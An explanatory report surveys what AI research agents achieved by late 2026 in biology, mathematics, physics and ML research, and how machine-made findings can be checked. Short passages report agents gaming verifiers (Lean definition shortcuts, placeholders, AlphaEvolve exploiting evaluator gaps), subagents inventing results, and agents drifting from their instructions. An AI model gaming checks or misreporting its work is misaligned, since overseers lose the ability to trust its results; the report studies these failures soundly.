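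In the same month, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its agents, running on the model Claude Mythos 5, were asked to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

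An agent made the discovery while working outside its main line of work. In raw DNA from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, it noticed evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells make a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

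Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with only high-level direction from scientists. Some biologists objected. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) explains that the enzyme was already known and only the pattern around it is new. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

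The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a different problem, raised by an expert at the University of Copenhagen. The expert's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched that work. The match does not establish that the agents used the team's research, but even if they did not, another group had apparently been working on the same thing, which makes the finding less novel.

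Anthropic's protein designs have had a clearer test. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had designed working binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 target proteins (eWeek, *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 2026). Two outside laboratories tested the designs (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). A binder can be a starting point for a drug. Attaching to a target is easier to measure than a medical benefit, but it is only an early requirement for one.

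### Mathematics before October 2026

In February 2026, mathematicians set the First Proof challenge, ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, did best, solving six. By summer, agents were solving problems that nobody had solved.

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. An internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Each result came with a proof that a computer can check, according to a Forbes report on Slashdot.

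*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) credits AI agents with two more results, both on problems with roots in physics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows always stay smooth. OpenAI's proof from September shows that a flow can "blow up", meaning the smooth solution breaks down after a finite time.

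The other result is about percolation on an infinite grid, where each link between neighbouring points is kept with probability p. Above a critical value of p, the remaining links form an infinite connected cluster. The theorem is that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. Both results have formal proofs.

### The 372 results of 6 October

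OpenAI then released 372 results in one day, all from an unreleased internal model. Almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The model was given about 4,000 open problems and produced a publishable result on roughly one in eleven.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians have to check the other proofs by reading them. Within four days there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

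Mathematicians recognised some of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave over the long run. The trick, developed by human mathematicians, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object that is easier to handle. OpenAI's model applied it in new places, using it and two papers that build on it to solve two problems that Sauer considers very far apart.

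In the same collection, Tim Santens singles out the quasi-Riemann result as something that had seemed like science fiction. The Riemann hypothesis is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all have real part 1/2. The "quasi" version is the weaker claim that their real parts all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

### Famous problems since then

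*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, working with internal Claude models. Alpöge and Claude have since posted a Lean proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. A specialist worked alongside the models on this result, whereas most of the October results needed only a prompt.

In theoretical computer science, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in work released on 26 October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps.

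The AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to n. If the exponent were √n, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take 2^10 steps, or about a thousand, instead of 2^100. The actual algorithm may be much slower than this. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish that those problems are hard. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open.

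The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, for which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with another. Computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, as Herbst (2026) explains in *167 Years, Then a Week*. It compares two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

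determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both add up many products, but the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. According to the new theorem, no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both companies' proofs have Lean versions.

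In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can deform continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly (without creases). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof.

djbinder has measured the whole wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Epoch AI's *open problems* applies a stricter test and counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously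 came from AI.

In djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures do not support the common suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for, and seldom proves general theorems.

Practical uses have been slower to appear. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of none for the October results. One of those results is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, that improves on the usual method by far too little to matter in practice. Aaronson expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas.

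Cryptography may be the first exception. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods, but Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many are variations on recent papers. In one problem, the agent has to adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and solve the resulting equations numerically. Each answer is hard to guess and usually a number, so grading does not depend on how convincing the reasoning sounds.

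| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Each agent ran only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers had leaked.

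Several more of Astra's answers at first seemed wrong but turned out to be right once the experts had found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem with established physics benchmarks, where experts who regraded the answers found faulty evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

The one problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. Its answer also depended on a slightly loose reading of the question.

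These calculations are new, and a few might be publishable, but Chandra and colleagues deliberately left out important open problems. As of October, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. Physicists do use agents in original work, such as Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi's research on jamming, the transition in which loose particles lock into a rigid mass.

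### Why some fields move faster

Much of the difference between the fields comes from how hard results are to check. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that a computer can verify a candidate in mathematics or program search at almost no expense, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, likewise find agents most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion they set in advance.

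Frequent failure matters less when results are easy to check. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but those attempts mainly used computing time. A biology laboratory cannot test that many ideas. In the leukaemia study, only the few candidates that oncologists had chosen went into cell tests, so a good drug that Co-Scientist ranked too low would never have been tested.

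Checking is one constraint on research agents, and the supply of precisely stated problems is another. Mathematicians have long lists of such problems that they can give an agent, whereas a physicist often has to work out which calculation would answer the question. This difference helps explain why agents' results in physics don't look more like those in mathematics, even though the answers in TheoPhysEval are also easy to check. Chandra and colleagues place the work of choosing a calculation before the stage at which their agents excel.

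In medicine, a successful lab test is only an early step toward showing that a drug works. Peltz's assay showed that two drugs reduce scarring in liver cells, but not whether a safe dose would get enough of either drug to the liver or whether patients would live longer. Answering those questions requires more preclinical work and then clinical trials, which can take years. Automated laboratories can run more assays at once, but as Google DeepMind notes, they cannot make cells grow faster.

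## Can a research agent do open-ended research without a human?

In most successes so far, such as OpenAI's results in mathematics, a person had already stated the question precisely. In open-ended research, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Agents have done much worse at this, although the most thorough test covered only two research questions and used models that are no longer the newest.

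### Fixed scores and open questions

Suppose the researcher in the coffee study gives an agent the sleep data and asks for a program that predicts how long each volunteer slept. The agent can try a thousand programs and keep the one with the smallest error on nights that weren't used to build it. If the researcher instead asks whether afternoon coffee is bad for sleep, there is no score to go by. The agent has to decide what "bad" means, which data could settle the question and when the evidence is strong enough to stop, and it has to notice when an approach is hopeless.

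*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of testing research agents. A benchmark sets tasks that a program can score, such as training a small language model to answer questions better. This takes few resources and is repeatable, but it works only where someone can define success as a number in advance. In blind peer review, an agent writes a whole paper, and referees judge it without knowing who or what wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues introduce the third method, shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result.

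### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

In 2025, the AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its manuscripts for blind review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The developers judged none of the three manuscripts good enough for the main conference.

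With a 70% acceptance rate, getting at least one of three manuscripts accepted is not difficult. If each manuscript were as good as a typical submission and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Even if each manuscript had only a 30% chance, it would be about 66%.

People picked the three manuscripts from a larger set of outputs, so the one-in-three success rate reflects their selection as well as the system's performance.

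An acceptance is even weaker evidence of a system's ability if the developer doesn't report rejections. If each of a system's papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 40 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the developer announces only that one, nobody can distinguish the system from one whose papers are nearly always accepted.

Peer review is also noisy. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

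Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees, so this was not a test of an agent working alone.

### Five runs with nothing left out

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) avoided the selection problem by reporting five consecutive runs. In each, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote its own candidate questions, chose one and did the study on a laptop, with 12 hours to produce a draft. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two hours to revise it. All five runs ended in a finished paper without research advice from a person.

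Other language models judged the five papers to be at or near workshop level. This is weaker evidence than judgment by human experts, but it covers every run. One of the five was a pilot. Fujimura decided to count it after seeing three of the later results, and disclosed this as a departure from the original plan.

People still influenced what the agents studied. Fujimura had developed the instructions over 13 earlier runs. In the first, which specified no field, the agent picked a variation on a classic probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. In a later run on computer science, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited its own storage and computing. Fujimura then stopped specifying a field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems,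 and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions changed too, but the person who writes them may still largely determine a study's subject, even without giving advice during the study.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues published their shadow evaluations in August 2026. They worked with the researchers who wrote two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

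The first paper, "Personas", asked whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second, "TabPFN", looked for a way to warn users when new data make a model that predicts from tables, such as medical records, less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers. The authors wrote the agents' questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set budgets large enough to address them.

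Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for graphics processors (GPUs) to run experiments, and full access to a virtual computer and the web. Its task was to write a paper worthy of a top AI conference. The original authors then graded it as they would a conference submission:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
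|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject".

The agents did complete the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

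The agents also produced a few minor results that interested the authors. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In one of these results, the Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Why both papers failed

The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and recognised some of their own early ideas among them. The agents began to have trouble when the first experiments gave disappointing results.

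The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them mainly on data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could not provide a useful alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues see both decisions as poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs.

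The agents also failed to respond creatively to criticism. They sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and graded it like a conference referee. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not design a stronger experiment or find a better way to frame the question.

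Both agents also failed to backtrack. Either could have given the original question to a new copy of itself with no memory of the failed approach. They routinely used such subagents for other jobs, but rarely to start again.

Both agents used their resources badly, leaving more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text written by people, who work far more slowly.

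The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which the agents followed their instructions less and less as the run went on. They at first acknowledged the rules on exploration time but later ignored them. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which here would mean winning a high score with an attractive but unsupported claim. The agents usually dropped attractive claims when a test contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

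To check whether the scaffold or the model caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between settings. It still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in a different way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and most of the money was gone before it began to scale up a promising solution.

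### How much the shadow evaluations can show

There were only five runs: two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs and the repeat. They covered two questions, both in machine learning. The same failures might be less common in research that needs less creativity.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harder on a different approach. Correcting for a small bias would not turn a 1 or a 2 into an acceptance, though, and the agents' own reviewers also rejected the drafts, though less harshly. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have published the expert reviews.

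The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the original authors had months and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that the question remained unresolved, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. More time alone would probably not have helped, since neither main run used up its budget.

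### Choosing experiments on TasteVal

On *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), the best agent did better than experts at designing experiments. The benchmark measures part of what researchers call "taste", a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Its eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts.

To separate taste from programming skill, the model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. After each experiment, the model receives a score and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one GPU or five days have passed. Human experts worked under the same conditions.

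The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It was compared with the best human attempt on each task, and those attempts could come from different people among the 24 experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary.

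This is strong evidence that agents can choose experiments well when they have a reliable score to guide them. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and told the model only that its work would be scored. The multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison disadvantaged the model because the human experts had seen their scores.

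The models won without inventing much. Another model classified 540 of their submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, and most combined known methods. The tasks apparently did not require invention, so they cannot show whether people are better at inventing. A community of 936 research agents was also weak at producing new ideas.

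Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness similar to one seen in the shadow evaluations. In the strongest human runs, researchers first measured how much the result varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

### What Anthropic's 26% counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, a figure that covers everyday work inside one company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of several figures that could let outsiders follow how far AI is building its own successors.

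The estimate uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads": it does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI divided each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. In February, the share at the "leads" level or above was under 1%.

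Claude therefore both did the work and judged its own share of it, and a model that overrates its share would inflate the figure. The rise since February is harder to explain by such a bias, unless the bias also grew. The figure also covers much more than open-ended research. It measures who does most of a task, and a person may still have chosen the task and decided whether the result was good.

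The evaluation nonprofit METR studied Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

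### Whether the results conflict

These results are compatible because they involve different research skills. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, whereas in TasteVal someone had already built a score that answered it. Anthropic's figure includes any task in model development, with people supervising.

The models and dates also differ, but they do not explain the whole gap. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote both rejected papers. With its reasoning set to maximum, its multiplier was 0.84, with a wide confidence interval that included equality with the best human attempts. Since roughly the same model could nearly match experts at improving a score but could not write an acceptable paper on an open question, the difference between the tasks must matter a great deal.

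Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Opus 5.5's multiplier is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, but nobody knows how much of this improvement carries over to work that isn't scored.

Anthropic's 26% is compatible with both findings. Much of the engineering in the shadow evaluations would probably count as led by AI on Anthropic's scale, since the agents did it from a written request with little help, but the resulting papers still failed. A company can gain a lot of speed by letting agents lead a large share of its work, as long as its researchers choose the directions and discard the bad results.

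### Tests of newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but do not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Access is one obstacle, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

METR has tested newer models on smaller tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, while their performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving exponentially.

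TasteVal leaves out the part of taste involved in choosing which problems to work on. TASTE, a separate benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether people and models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its answers on the 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time, and models did worse. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because the researchers could discuss their judgements with one another and revise them, while the models could not.

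The most recent models have had one relevant trial. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports giving Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work in November. None met the standard it expects of employees. Because these were individual tasks, the trial doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could now spend six days on an open question and write a paper that the original authors would accept.

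## How can anyone tell whether a machine-made finding is true?

The human authors in the shadow evaluations could judge the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Few machine-made findings are read by people with that experience, so whether to believe them depends on what other checks they have passed.

Ding and colleagues rank the possible checks in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and if an agent would struggle to get a false claim past it.

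| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Lean accepts a proof of VP ≠ VNP |
| II | Executable test, or a test on held-out data | AlphaEvolve's evaluation function scores a program |
| III | Physical measurement or simulation | An instrument measures the material that CAMEO chose |
| IV | Sources | A literature agent links each statement to a paper |
| V | Learned or indirect score | A model trained to recognise good answers rates a new one |
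| VI | Expert judgement | Oncologists assess proposed leukaemia drugs |
| VII | Agreement between agents | Several agents converge on one answer |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | GPT-4 grades ChemCrow's output |

Experts rank below automatic tests because persuasive text can mislead a person but cannot change a test result. The ranking does not reflect how much a check covers. For example, an expert can consider whether a result is important, which no test does. Most kinds of agent research in the survey rely heavily on tiers IV to VIII.

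One study can contain claims from several tiers. For example, Robin's claim that ripasudil affects cells in a dish is based on a measurement, but the claim that the drug would help patients is still based on argument. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-tested claim can make an untested one in the same study look more credible than it is.

### What a proof checker can settle

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel, which is small enough for people to inspect. If the kernel accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the theorem can be wrong only if the kernel has an error, so nobody needs to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

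But the kernel checks a formal statement, which may not be what the mathematicians meant. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 2 and so no exceptions. Such empty statements also turn up in real projects, where they are harder to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes one from kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases through the motion of their particles. The statement was true only because a class of functions it referred to contained nothing but the zero function. Lean accepted it, and human reviewers caught the problem.

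Models also take shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for containing a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result. Placeholders are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. A shortcut in a definition does not appear in that list because it changes what the statement means.

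Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This takes much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem matters. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, whereas "the Navier–Stokes problem" usually refers to a fluid without one. Lean can confirm the theorem, but mathematicians have to decide how much of the original question it answers.

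### From tests to opinions

An executable test runs the agent's code and compares the result with a requirement. A pass shows only that the code works on the tested cases, so AlphaEvolve could score well with a curve that broke the rules between the points its evaluator checked.

Held-out data are measurements that the agent did not use to build its model. If an agent fits an equation to half of a set of measurements and the equation predicts the other half, the equation has probably captured a real pattern. But several equations may predict the data equally well, so this test does not show which one is the true law. Any flaw in how the data were collected also affects the held-out data. If the wrist tracker in the coffee study counts lying still as sleep, it does so on the held-out nights too.

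A physical measurement covers only what the instruments can detect, and Ding and colleagues point out that it doesn't check the explanation of the result. An agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real result and then explain it in a way the evidence doesn't support.

Checking sources has a similar limit. It can confirm that a paper exists and supports a particular sentence, but an agent can cite papers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

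Experts can ask whether a measurement answers the question, but they can judge only what they see. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output without looking at the code. The agent never completed a full task, because many different bugs could have produced the same faulty output. Some arguments are also too long for people to follow. A computer eventually certified the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, after referees had spent years on it without being able to do so.

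The weakest check is to have a model judge a claim by reading about it. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, distinguish this kind of critique from verification. A critic may notice that a claim looks unsupported, which can improve the paper, but cannot establish from the text alone that the experiment took place as described. They argue that a paper should claim no more than its strongest available check can support.

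### The A-Lab dispute

Even a physical measurement has to be interpreted, and interpretation was the main problem in a long dispute about A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, presented A-Lab's first results. Chemistry World (2024) summarises the claim as 41 new inorganic compounds made in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

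A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with computed properties. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. If the target compound made up half of the product or less, the software tried another recipe.

A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A-Lab used Rietveld refinement to identify the product. In this method, software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is difficult to automate fully because, according to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), the standard measure of fit can be good for a wrong model or poor for a right one, so experts inspect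 the pattern itself before accepting a result.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed A-Lab's published patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

- For 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version of the compound was already known.
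- For 18, the model fitted the data very poorly.
- For 8, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- Three were compounds that other chemists had already reported.

The least obvious problem is atomic order. In a crystal that contains magnesium and nickel, the two metals can occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement or share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because random sharing is hard to compute. An ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, one of A-Lab's targets, should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and matched a disordered blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists had studied for years.

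For other elements, such as tin and antimony, the two arrangements give almost the same pattern, so diffraction may not distinguish them. Five of A-Lab's products contained lead and antimony and were related to the pigment Naples yellow. Leeman and colleagues think these products were probably disordered compounds reported in the 1980s.

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, had first raised these concerns on social media. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, arguing that it confirmed the compounds. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

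In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes, but diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They dropped one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake, so the result is now 36 of 57 targets. These 36 are a different set from the 36 products that the critics counted.

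Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. By this standard, A-Lab can succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. The correction gives good evidence that robots can plan and carry out syntheses guided by diffraction. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) interprets it the same way. However, the correction does not show that any of the 36 compounds was new to science.

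At least one later study, *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (2026), kept a person involved at this step. Software fitted the diffraction patterns for its 240 syntheses, and a specialist then checked every result, including whether other compounds might explain the pattern.

Novelty needs a separate check, because a compound missing from the main crystal database may still appear in an old paper. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) gives the example of TaCr₂O₆, which a generative model proposed but chemists had already made in a disordered form in 1971. The same study attempted to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or very nearly so. Only three formed as predicted and were new. A fourth had a new structure, but another group had reported its composition in 1974.

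### Why cheap hypotheses make checking harder

When most of the hypotheses under test are false, a positive result needs more scrutiny than it would if most were true. The reason is that even a good test sometimes passes a false hypothesis, and the more false hypotheses it has to deal with, the more of them get through. The share of positive results that are true is:

share true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

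The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the probability that a true hypothesis passes the test, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a false one does.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 hypotheses and 1% of them are true. A statistical test with 80% power detects 80 of the 100 true ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also passes 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 80 of the 575 positive results, or 14%, are true.

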